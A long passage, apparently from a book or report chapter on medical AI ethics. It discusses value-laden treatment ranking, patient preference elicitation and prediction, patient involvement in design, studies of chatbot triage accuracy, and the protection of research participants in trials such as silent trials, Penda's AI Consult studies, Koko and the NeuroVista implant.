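The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall set out this problem in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), using the example of Watson for Oncology, a since-discontinued IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Ranking treatments requires a standard for comparing their results, and any standard favours some results over others. Watson applied the same standard to every patient and didn't present it as a value judgement. Patients disagree about what matters, so a doctor who follows the ranking may treat a patient according to values the patient doesn't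 hold and has never heard about. McDougall warns that this could bring back *paternalism*, in which doctors decide what is good for their patients.

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer has two options. Treatment A gives her 36 months on average, with severe side effects for 18 of them. Treatment B gives her 30 months, with severe side effects for 4. Let *w* be the share of a month's worth that the side effects take away, in her own judgement. If *w* is 0 she doesn't mind them at all, and if it is 1 a month with them is worth nothing to her. Each treatment then scores

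months of life − *w* × months with side effects

| Weight on side effects (*w*) | Treatment A | Treatment B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | A |
| 0.2 | 32.4 | 29.2 | A |
| 0.6 | 25.2 | 27.6 | B |
| 0.9 | 19.8 | 26.4 | B |

The order reverses at a weight of about 0.43, even though the medical facts stay the same. A tool that ranks by survival alone in effect sets *w* to 0 for everyone.

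In *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall that advice is different from a decision, which the doctor and patient still make. He is right that a ranking forces nobody to do anything, but the experiments on reliance show that clinicians often follow the system's suggestions, and a patient who hears only about the first treatment on the list cannot choose between the treatments. The danger is much smaller if the doctor shows her both, with the expected months of life and the side effects of each.

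### Asking patients what matters to them

McDougall thinks such systems could support shared decisions better than many doctors do now, provided they ask each patient about her values and rank the treatments accordingly. In the example, software could ask the woman how many months without side effects would be as good as ten months with them. If she says seven, her *w* is 0.3 and treatment A ranks first. The software could also show that B would rank first if she minded the side effects somewhat more, so she can see how close the decision is.

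Her answer may change, though. People who live with an illness often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect they would, and someone in her third week of nausea may rate hers lower. If her answers imply 0.3 on Monday and 0.5 on Thursday, the ranking flips. Software that names a winner each time would mislead her, and it should instead report that the two treatments are too close to rank.

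The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between radiation and surgery, which carries some risk of immediate death but gives better long-term survival. When the figures showed how many patients would live, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same figures showed how many would die. The wording also swayed physicians. An interface can show both versions side by side, but someone still has to decide which comes first, and that shouldn't be a company that sells one of the treatments.

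Some values can't be expressed as a weight. A patient who wants to be well enough for her daughter's wedding in five months cares far more about those five months than about the average over three years. Software could record that goal in her own words and pass it to the doctor, who can ask whether treatment could start after the wedding.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

None of this helps a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia. A relative usually has to decide as the patient would have, and relatives are often wrong. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2006, most of them using hypothetical cases, and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time.

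Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate the patient's choice from what similar people say they want. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. They would further train an LLM on the patient's own emails, social media posts and past medical decisions, then ask it what she would choose. This answers the objection that the earlier version treats a person as the average of her age group. It could also spare relatives some distress and might help patients who have no relatives.

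Nobody can check the prediction for the patients who need it. Researchers can test the model on people who are still able to answer, but success with them doesn't show that it works for someone whose outlook has changed during four years of dementia. Many people have also never written anything about ventilators or feeding tubes. An LLM will produce an answer anyway, possibly in the patient's own style, and a grieving son may find it hard to contradict something that sounds like his mother. A hospital that is short of beds also stands to gain if the model predicts that a patient would refuse treatment.

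Patients may care about more than accuracy. One woman might want her husband to decide for her because she trusts him, even if software could predict her wishes more accurately, while another might prefer the software because she doesn't want to burden her own husband. Patients can state these preferences in advance, and a hospital shouldn't use the software without that permission.

Even with permission, it would be safer to treat the output as evidence for the relative than as a decision. The software could show him the relevant passages, such as an email about her own father's last weeks in intensive care. He can read and judge that email, which he can't do with an 81% probability that she would refuse treatment. If the record contains nothing relevant, the software should give no prediction.

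### From consultation to control

A patient can say how much each outcome matters to her, but the designers still choose which outcomes she is asked about. If they overlook incontinence or the cost of travel, she can't give it a weight. Patients can influence these choices only if they take part in the design, and their level of involvement can vary widely.

When patients are *consulted*, they comment on something and the designers decide how to respond. The British team that built the mock decision-support tools consulted a patient panel about the test cases. In *joint design*, patients comment and also help work out what to build. A *vote* gives them a formal say in which proposals go ahead, though their influence depends on how many votes they have and who writes the proposals. Patients have the most control when they *start the project*, because they choose the problem.

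In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism when nothing guarantees that people's views will be taken into account. The same criticism applies to a medical AI project that invites two patients to a meeting and then calls itself patient-centred. But a higher degree of involvement doesn't always give patients more influence. Twenty patients consulted before any code is written may change the design more than the same number voting on the colour of a finished screen.

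### Six workshops in Geneva

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tried at Geneva University Hospitals, that other hospitals could use to have patients and clinicians decide together what an AI system should disclose. The method consists of six workshops of about an hour, short enough for a lunch break, and each uses the results of the one before.

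1. Participants answer seven open questions on sticky notes, such as what they dislike about AI, before anyone has explained the subject to them. The researchers sort the answers into themes.
2. The team compares the themes with three existing standards, including the EU AI Act, and draws up a list of possible requirements. Each participant sorts them into essential, useful or accessory, without considering whether they are feasible.
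3. Participants consider five uses of AI, from a public symptom chatbot to a system that recommends treatment. For each one they rate the risk and the least transparency they would accept.
4. They hear a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what methods for explaining AI can and can't do, and then repeat the ratings.
5. Lawyers answer the questions that have come up so far, for example about liability and consent.
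6. The team proposes concrete features. Small mixed groups rate each one as unacceptable, in need of rework or satisfactory, and can suggest their own.

In the second workshop, 84% of participants rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, more than for any other requirement. The technical briefing changed the ratings by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In the final workshop, participants gave 151 verdicts on proposed features. They accepted 79 features as they stood and rejected only two, and most of the rest needed more discussion or rework. One of the rejected features would have recorded the AI's involvement in the patient's prescription or care plan. An expert drafting rules alone might well have made that feature compulsory.

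Bjelogrlic and colleagues deny that patients' involvement was tokenistic, pointing out that patients' views on consent shaped the requirements for particular uses. Some doubt remains, because only six of the 31 people first selected were patient, caregiver or parent partners, while 11 were health professionals. Participants also proposed just four of the 151 features. Each small group agreed on a single rating, so the totals can't show whether patients were outvoted. A hospital repeating the method could fix much of this by giving patients half the seats and recording their votes separately.

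### Does involvement change anything?

Developers can answer the charge of tokenism by naming decisions that patients changed. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several such decisions in the design of P&P Care, a chatbot for Chinese communities with few doctors. Patients, caregivers and community health workers took part from the start. In a pilot in Beijing, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so the team added voice input. In a mountainous rural area, only four of ten consultations were completed because of poor connections, so engineers added functions that work offline. Patients also asked for very short training videos, and the team cut them to 30 seconds or less.

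These changes probably let more people use the chatbot, but their effect on health is unknown. In the team's randomised trial of 2,113 participants, both groups used the jointly designed chatbot, and one group also got the training modules. That group showed more awareness of their health needs in their conversations (2.95 against 2.34 on a five-point scale). This is evidence that the training helped, but the trial can't show what joint design added because nobody used a version designed without patients.

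A related project comes a little closer to measuring the effect of joint design. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares PreA, a jointly designed chatbot, with a copy trained further on recordings of 515 real consultations in local clinics. In simulated cases, experts rated the original's diagnoses at 4.67 out of 5 and the copy's at 2.47. The copy had learned to imitate rushed consultations and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases. This is a good reason not to train software indiscriminately on what doctors do. But both versions began with the same joint design, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect either.

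Researchers could directly test the effect of involving patients by building two versions from one model, one with patients and one without, and randomly assigning people to use them. The two Chinese trials together enrolled more than 4,000 people, so such a trial is feasible. Until someone runs one, the case for involving patients rests on specific improvements, such as voice input, and on the fairness of giving people a say in software that affects them.

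### Insulin systems that patients built

The strongest example of patients leading design comes from type 1 diabetes. Dana Lewis, who has the condition, worried that she would sleep through her glucose monitor's alarms, and the manufacturer's device had no way to make them louder. She and her collaborators found a way to access the data and made their own alarm. They then built a system that adjusted her insulin automatically, and in 2015 they published the design as OpenAPS. Other patients and parents developed related systems called Loop and AndroidAPS. These systems use conventional algorithms that people can read, and they don't need machine learning.

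Users could set their own glucose target, the assumptions behind each dose and the maximum insulin the system could add, whereas a clinician sets the limits in UpDoc. Users could also raise the target temporarily before exercise, or switch the automation off at any time. By contrast, Medtronic's first commercial system, approved in 2016, had a fixed target that users could only raise temporarily.

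The builders also designed for failure, and had good reason to, because their own software would dose them while they slept. OpenAPS changed the background flow of insulin through temporary commands that typically lapsed after 30 minutes, so if the controller crashed, the pump went back to its normal programme. AndroidAPS makes new users complete a series of tasks before it unlocks full automation.

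The CREATE trial in New Zealand, which Mercedes Burnside and colleagues published in 2022, tested a version of AndroidAPS in 97 people aged 7 to 70. After 24 weeks, its users spent 71.2% of the time in the recommended glucose range, compared with 54.5% for people who had a pump and a glucose sensor without automation. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or about three hours and 20 minutes a day. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. Participants got a ready-made system and training, so the trial doesn't show how safely people build one at home. It also didn't compare AndroidAPS with a commercial automated system.

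Regulators found patient-built insulin-dosing systems hard to classify, because the developers gave away code and instructions and each user assembled the device. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient's home-assembled system gave too much insulin in response to falsely high glucose readings, and the patient needed medical treatment. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of the patients' Loop app that a non-profit had submitted for formal review. The two decisions are consistent, because the FDA objected to untested combinations of parts and accepted the patients' design once an organisation took responsibility for testing and maintaining it.

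People who build their own insulin systems are not typical patients, because building one takes time, money and technical confidence. Early builders also needed old pumps with a security flaw that let other devices control them. A system that suits these builders may offer far too many settings for someone who has just been diagnosed, so patient-led projects still need to involve other patients.

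### Members of the public with a chatbot

Far more patients now use AI they had no part in designing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs help people make medical decisions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK read everyday medical scenarios and decided which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

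| | LLMs alone | People using LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The people using LLMs chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left things out; 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with incomplete information. Second, many people failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered 2.2 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and users' final answers were barely more accurate. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by roughly 26 percentage points before a correct suggestion reached the user and another 34 afterwards. Small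 differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

OpenAI objects that its current models answer health questions much better than the one in the study, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. In the same article, Ethan Goh of Stanford points out that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Both objections are fair, though one of the study's co-authors replies in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that tests of newer systems have found the same problems.

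Newer tests still show errors. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found that newer models were no better overall. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 did best of three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

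However, none of these tests involved people using the models, so they can't show whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the more general criticism that most tests give the model a finished description, whereas a patient first has to work out what is worth mentioning. Doctors work this out by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66.

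### When the software asks the questions

A chatbot can also take a patient's history. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The user led the conversation in one version, and the chatbot asked for more information in the other four. Among 517 people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses included the clinician's 78% of the time when it asked standard medical questions and 72% when it chose its own. The user-led version did significantly worse.

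This addresses the first loss in the Oxford-led study but doesn't test the second, because Breda and colleagues scored the software's list of suggestions, not what people concluded from it. Someone who gets five suggestions, one of them correct, may still choose a wrong one.

The Chinese chatbot PreA avoids that problem by sending its conclusions to a doctor. It runs on a model that Tao and colleagues call GPT-4.0 mini. In their trial at two hospitals, 2,069 patients either saw a specialist as usual or first spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, which asked questions over roughly nine turns and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, and patients who used it found communication easier (3.99 against 3.44 out of 5). Patients who used PreA alone did as well as those who had help from staff.

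Several differences from the Oxford-led study could explain the better result. PreA asked the questions, so patients didn't have to guess what mattered, and they could speak instead of typing. Above all, a specialist read the report and then saw the patient, so nobody had to pick a diagnosis from a chat. But the two studies also measured different things, and Tao and colleagues didn't test whether patients understood their condition or whether the specialists' diagnoses were more often right. The specialists' ratings of the reports are also less impressive than they look, because the usual-care report contained only the patient's age and sex.

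A Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), gives a cleaner test of design because it compared two chatbots running on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was an ordinary chatbot, and the other guided people through preparing for an appointment. They looked identical and differed only in their hidden instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the guided version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the others. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading rated the guided conversations as more complete. Only 59 people later reported on an actual visit, too few to show whether the preparation helped there.

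The same study found no significant correlation between patients' and clinicians' ratings of a conversation. A developer who follows user satisfaction could therefore make a chatbot more popular without making it medically better. An earlier Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), found that people preferred a chatbot that asked about their situation and kept its best answer so far in a separate column, but didn't measure whether the answers were right.

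More structure can also cause new errors. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that giving seven LLMs more clinical information reduced their errors overall. But when given the complete procedure, six of the seven became more likely to move the patient on to the next step too early. A chatbot guiding someone through a dressing change, for example, should check that the wound is clean before explaining how to cover it.

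Sending a report to the doctor may also help patients who are afraid to mention that they used AI. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, surveyed people in Poland through social media. Of 519 who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% answered "no" when asked if they had told a doctor about it. Among 235 who answered "no" and hadn't skipped a visit because of AI, 86% gave fear of a bad reaction as a reason. The survey didn't confirm that the visits took place, and its respondents don't represent all Polish patients. With PreA, the doctor reads the report before seeing the patient, so the patient doesn't have to raise the subject. A general-purpose chatbot could similarly write a one-page summary of symptoms and questions for the patient to check, correct and hand over.

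## Protecting people who take part in research on medical AI

The patients who tried PreA, the history-taking chatbot, had come to hospital for treatment, but they also helped researchers test whether the software worked. Research participants accept some risk or inconvenience partly for other people's benefit, so research has stricter rules on consent and review than ordinary care.

When researchers test software made for clinicians, it can be unclear who the participants are. In the Kenyan studies of AI Consult, only clinical officers saw the alerts, and reviewers judged their decisions. But the alerts could also change which medicine a patient received. Both officers and patients were participants, and they needed protection from different risks. Patients could have received worse care, and managers could have obtained records of the officers' mistakes.

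### Research or quality improvement

Hospitals constantly change how they work and check the results, a practice called *quality improvement*. US federal rules define *research* as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on people normally requires review by an ethics committee and consent from participants, while quality improvement generally requires neither. The committee can waive consent for research if the risk is minimal, asking everyone would be impracticable, and other conditions are met.

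This distinction depends on a project's purpose, which is a poor guide to its risk for patients. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions* describes a tool that helped staff at a Utah cancer centre find patients who might be eligible for hospital-level care at home. The university's ethics board classed the project as quality improvement, so it needed no oversight. In Rotterdam, a committee decided that a study of AI alerts about bedsores fell outside Dutch research law and did not need patients' consent, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts*. Both decisions may have been reasonable, since the tools pointed staff towards patients who might need more care. But a hospital could also class a test of software that picks patients for early discharge as quality improvement, and a mistake by that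 software could be much more dangerous.

Some projects that do count as research also go ahead without consent. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* points out that committees consider many AI trials minimal-risk and waive consent for them. Patients may then never learn that they were in a trial. The paper argues that researchers should at least tell patients when a trial may affect clinical decisions. A line in the appointment letter is usually practicable, even when asking 10,000 people to sign a form is not, and it gives patients a chance to object.

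### Two studies in the same clinics

Penda Health's two studies of AI Consult show how much participants' protection depends on whether a study is labelled quality improvement or a trial. The quality improvement study ended on April 18, 2025, and the trial began four days later in largely the same clinics. Amref Health Africa's ethics committee approved both studies, which tested nearly identical software.

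| | Quality improvement study | Randomised trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' consent | Penda's general consent form | Written consent to this trial, before the consultation |
| Officers' consent | Only for a survey | Written consent to take part |
| Safety monitoring | Penda's own reporting process | Independent board as well as the researchers |

Korom and colleagues explain that the committee required no additional consent for the first study because patients received the care they would have had anyway during Penda's rollout. The researchers used only routine records, without patients' names. This is a good argument about the analysis, which added no medical risk, but it doesn't cover the rollout. The study excluded about 22% of otherwise eligible visits because the patient had not agreed to the general form. Penda assigned AI Consult by officer, though, so the software would still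 have checked those patients' notes if their officer had it.

Patients could also withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended, but only those who knew about the study could use this right.

The officers were also in an awkward position, because Penda compared them with one another on unresolved red warnings, but the researchers sought their written consent only for the anonymous survey. Employers can monitor work without calling it research, but once they publish the results for others to learn from, their staff have become research participants.

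In the trial that followed, 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined to take part. Agweyu and colleagues then excluded 570 patients who had agreed, because the officers who saw them had not consented. The researchers attributed such problems to shift changes, patients' preferences and other routines of a busy clinic. It was reasonable to exclude about 5% of consenting patients to respect the officers' choice.

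Agweyu and colleagues told patients that a tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician had it. This made patients' views of AI less likely to influence their answers in follow-up calls. The trial also excluded people who lacked the mental capacity to consent and people who needed emergency treatment. This protected them from being enrolled without permission, but it also means the trial provides no evidence that AI Consult is safe for them, and a clinic that adopts it may well use it in their care.

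### What the principles mean for an interface

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, sets out three principles for research on people. *Respect for persons* means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. *Beneficence* means keeping harm low and benefits high, and *justice* means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, turns similar ideas into more detailed duties for researchers.

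Under the Declaration, participants can withdraw at any time without reprisal. A patient who taps "leave the study" in an app probably expects the researchers to stop collecting her data, delete what they have and turn the software off. The researchers may be able to do only some of this, because it is hard to remove the influence of her records from a model already trained on them. Before she joins, the screen should show what she can't undo later. *Decoding informed consent*, a JMIR analysis of consent forms from AI trials, recommends giving participants explicit choices about their data after withdrawal and telling them if the model changes during the trial.

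Respect for persons applies to clinicians as well. Under the Declaration, researchers should be particularly cautious when a potential participant depends on the person seeking consent, and someone independent should seek it instead. Penda staff were among the researchers in both studies, and an officer may find it hard to refuse her employer. A study interface should also keep her individual results from her managers unless she has agreed to share them.

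Beneficence requires that someone have the power to stop the system. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The researchers had to report serious events to it within 48 hours. There were 33 such events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to AI Consult. But a board can't react within minutes if software starts giving dangerous advice at night, so someone at the clinic also needs a way to switch it off. Smaller faults also need quick correction. A configuration error in the trial gave some control-group officers access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits before staff corrected it.

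Justice also concerns the care people can get after the software gives a result. An instant result from an eye camera is of limited use to a child who must wait a year to see the nearest specialist. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (2026), consulted 14 experts about a trial of automated eye screening for young people with diabetes. Several worried that screening would find disease in people who couldn't get treatment. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on their recommendations, proposes that before enrolling anyone, each site document how many referrals it can handle, and that the trial's budget state who pays for follow-up care.

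### Testing in stages

Researchers can limit the danger to participants by letting the software affect care gradually.

| Stage | What researchers learn about interaction | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent trial | Whether data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would get, but little about their response | Loss of privacy, and dangers that nobody acts on |
| Small supervised use | Whether users notice, understand and follow the advice, and how it disrupts their work | Wrong advice affects a few patients despite close checking |
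| Randomised trial | Whether using the software changes decisions and patients' health | Wrong advice affects many patients, with less checking |

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report a failure that the first stage caught. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. On old images, its AUC was 0.90, meaning it gave an obstructed kidney a higher score than an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In a silent trial in Toronto, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the team's chosen threshold, the model flagged all 523 kidneys, including 387 with no obstruction. In live use, these errors could have led to needless operations or to tests involving catheters and radioactive tracers.

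Much of the problem was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new ones were PNG files. The team found this fault without changing any child's care. After they converted the files and gave the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney, the AUC rose to 0.85. It reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

A silent trial can also include some interaction. *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment* (Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit, also in Toronto. Medical trainees who are not responsible for the patients during the study scan a code at the bedside and rate the child's risk of deteriorating. The tablet then shows the model's estimate, which the trainee can correct, explaining why. Researchers can compare the trainee's ratings before and after seeing the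 estimate to learn how much the model sways her, and her explanations suggest what the model has missed.

The trainees volunteer and receive compensation. The ethics board waived consent for patients because their care would not change and asking each one would be impracticable. The waiver is reasonable, but Tonekaboni and colleagues write that "no patients were included", although the six-month trial could assess as many as 1,200 children. These children are participants in any ordinary sense, because the study uses their medical data and people assess them at their bedsides. Saying that the study includes no patients makes it easier to forget to tell the children's parents about it.

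A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found that silent trials varied widely, had no formal guidelines and sometimes measured things of no clinical use. The university's *Project CANAIRI* is developing standards that would add human factors to the usual checks of accuracy.

A silent trial can't show whether a tired nurse will read an alert, so the next step is to let a few clinicians use the software while someone checks its advice. For example, Nolla plans to have a physician review each prescription beforehand for its first 100 acne patients. If none of 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level, so researchers need to keep looking for harm in the larger trial that follows.

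### When a silent system finds a danger

Suppose a sepsis alarm is triggered for a patient whose nurse has noticed nothing, but the study protocol keeps the alarm hidden from staff, and the patient dies. The family could reasonably ask why the hospital had a warning on its computers and told nobody.

The researchers could answer that an alarm isn't worth acting on until someone has tested it. Most alarms from the invented sepsis system described earlier were false, and responding to each one would take staff away from other patients. Staff who acted on the Toronto kidney model's output would have been responding to noise. This answer is convincing at the start of a silent trial, but less so after the alarm has spent months identifying patients whom staff missed. The protocol should therefore state in advance which results will end the silent trial.

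It also matters whether a person can check the finding. If a silent program marks a large lung mass that the radiologist's report left out, another radiologist can confirm it on the scan. A week's delay is acceptable for such a finding, so the team can review these marks weekly and contact the patient's doctor. If they first record what the original report contained, they can still compare it with the program's output. Weekly review is too slow for sepsis, so the researchers could pay an independent clinician to check the most extreme alarms as they occur, or ask the ethics committee to approve withholding the alarms and explain why.

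Researchers sometimes arrange for nobody to see the AI's output until the trial ends. This spares them a difficult choice during the trial, but they are still responsible for deciding not to look. In the Toronto plan, the trainees see the output on a tablet. A trainee who comes to believe that a child is deteriorating should tell the care team, whether that belief came from examining the child or from the tablet.

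Penda faced a version of this dilemma when its quality improvement study ran the software in "shadow mode" for officers without AI Consult, logging its alerts but hiding them. Penda's reviewers considered the red alerts generally good, so some of the hidden ones probably contained useful advice. Penda could reply that these patients received its usual care, and that nobody yet knew whether the alerts improved anyone's health. The later trial supports that reply, since it found no significant reduction in treatment failures.

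Eye screening raises a related problem even though patients get their results. An expert consulted by Nichol and colleagues asked whether researchers may "just sit back and watch" how many children with a positive result see a specialist. The trial is partly meant to measure this, and helping every family immediately would prevent that. The expert suggested waiting for a reasonable period and then making appointments for those who have none, which seems right for a disease that usually develops slowly.

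The dilemma can return after a hospital adopts the software. If doctors use a risk score to prevent illness, fewer high-risk patients will fall ill, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the danger they were in. One remedy is a *hold-out set*, a group of patients whose doctors don't receive the score. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) concludes that this may be acceptable in some settings, but that more accurate scores for everyone else may not justify it, particularly without informed consent. Withholding a score of unproven value does these patients little harm, but if trials have shown that the score saves lives, patients should at least be able to refuse to join the hold-out set.

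### What researchers have to report about users

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report about AI studies. SPIRIT-AI covers the plan for a trial, CONSORT-AI covers the published results, and DECIDE-AI covers small early studies in live care. Under SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, researchers should state which version of the software they used, who handled its input and what expertise they had, what the output was, and how it contributed to decisions. Under CONSORT-AI, they should also report an analysis of the software's errors.

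DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers human factors in more detail. Researchers who follow it report how they recruited patients and users, how they trained the users, how they evaluated usability, and whether users improved with practice. They also report how often users disagreed with the software and why. Readers need this information to tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice or from users not following good advice.

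These guidelines make problems visible but do not prevent them, since researchers can accurately describe an unsafe interface. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* (2026) adds that DECIDE-AI and similar guidance are not designed to assess how an algorithm's errors affect patients. Olsen reports in *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* that none of 41 machine-learning trials fully followed CONSORT-AI, although many of them appeared before the guideline or soon after it.

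*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* proposes adding obligations to protocols. For example, if the software performs worse for one group of patients, the protocol should already state whether the researchers will modify the software, restrict its use or stop.

### Why planted errors need invented patients

The experiments on over-reliance gave clinicians advice that the researchers knew was wrong. Doing the same during real care would expose patients to avoidable harm without benefiting them. Clinicians couldn't protect them because they wouldn't know which advice was false. Researchers therefore use invented patients or past cases, where a wrong answer can't change anyone's treatment.

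This makes the experiments less realistic. A radiology department might partly solve this by adding an invented patient's scan, with a false AI mark, to a working day's list and removing it before anyone acted on the report. Airport security systems test screeners in a similar way, by inserting fictional images of weapons among real baggage scans. Staff would need to agree beforehand to occasional tests, and the department would have to avoid busy periods, because reading the invented scan would take time away from real patients.

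Researchers who mislead clinicians in these experiments owe them an explanation afterwards. The ethics code of the American Psychological Association requires psychologists to explain a deception as early as feasible and to let participants withdraw their data. A useful debriefing would show each clinician which recommendations were false and what the correct answers were, so that she doesn't carry the errors into her own practice. It should also state the error rate and explain that the researchers chose it, because a doctor who leaves believing that a tool is wrong half the time may reject its good advice the next day. Nobody should pass a clinician's score to her employer.

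### Koko and the consent of the recipient

In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3, an LLM from OpenAI, to provide mental health support to about 4,000 people. Volunteers answering someone's message could ask the model for a draft, edit it and send it. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages more highly than messages written by people alone, and that response times halved. But he said the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

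Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in, that everyone knew about it during the few days it ran, and that he could have worded his announcement better. He also argued that the project was exempt from informed consent requirements.

The volunteer who asked for a draft had clearly chosen to use AI, whereas the recipient was reportedly told by a label on the message that it had been written with "Koko Bot". The recipient would see this label only when the message arrived, and someone used to bots that simply pass messages along might not realise that this one had helped write it. Agreeing to receive such messages is also different from agreeing to have one's ratings used in an experiment.

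Whether the law required Koko to get consent depends on which research rules applied to it. US federal research rules mainly cover studies that receive federal funding or take place at institutions that have agreed to follow the rules, and FDA rules cover studies of products the FDA regulates. A private service outside both sets of rules can often test its software on users without review by an ethics committee, but those users are no less vulnerable than patients at a university hospital.

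Koko could have asked people before they posted whether they would accept help written partly by AI, and separately whether researchers could study their responses. It could then have randomly assigned only those who said yes to both, while everyone else received the same human support. Telling people might have lowered the ratings, but that doesn't justify hiding the AI. An honest service would have to disclose it in normal use, so the study should test the version with disclosure.

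### NeuroVista and the end of a trial

A trial that began in Melbourne in 2010 tested an implant made by the US company NeuroVista in 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Electrodes recorded activity from the surface of the brain, and software that was adapted to each person estimated the risk of a seizure. A handheld device showed a blue light for low risk, white for moderate and red for high. Mark Cook and colleagues reported the results in 2013.

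One participant, Rita Leggett, came to feel that the implant was part of her. Its warnings gave her time to take medicine or get somewhere safe, and she felt able to do things she had avoided. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and the participants were told to have their devices removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers. She resisted removal longer than anyone else in the trial, but surgeons took the implant out against her wishes.

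The philosopher Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six participants who had received an implant that predicts epileptic seizures and displays its warnings with a light. They found that the implant gave some a greater sense of control but caused others severe distress. The light also reminds users all day that they have epilepsy. Researchers testing such a display should regularly ask participants about both reactions and let them turn the light off without leaving the study.

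The people running the trial faced a hard choice at its end because leaving the implant in would have been risky. An implant without a company behind it may have nobody to repair it or replace its battery, and it can still cause an infection. The main failure came earlier, when nobody secured the money to support the device if it worked. The Declaration of Helsinki now requires sponsors and researchers to arrange care in advance for participants who still need an intervention that the trial found beneficial and reasonably safe. They must describe these arrangements when seeking consent, and an ethics committee must approve any exception.

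Even that rule might not have helped Leggett. Cook and colleagues found no significant change in their measures of clinical benefit after four months, so the sponsor could have argued that the trial had not shown a benefit. A fairer rule for implants would also count benefit to individual participants. Before surgery, the company could set aside money for several years of maintenance, removal of the device and psychological support afterwards. Participants also need to know who owns the device and what happens if the company fails.

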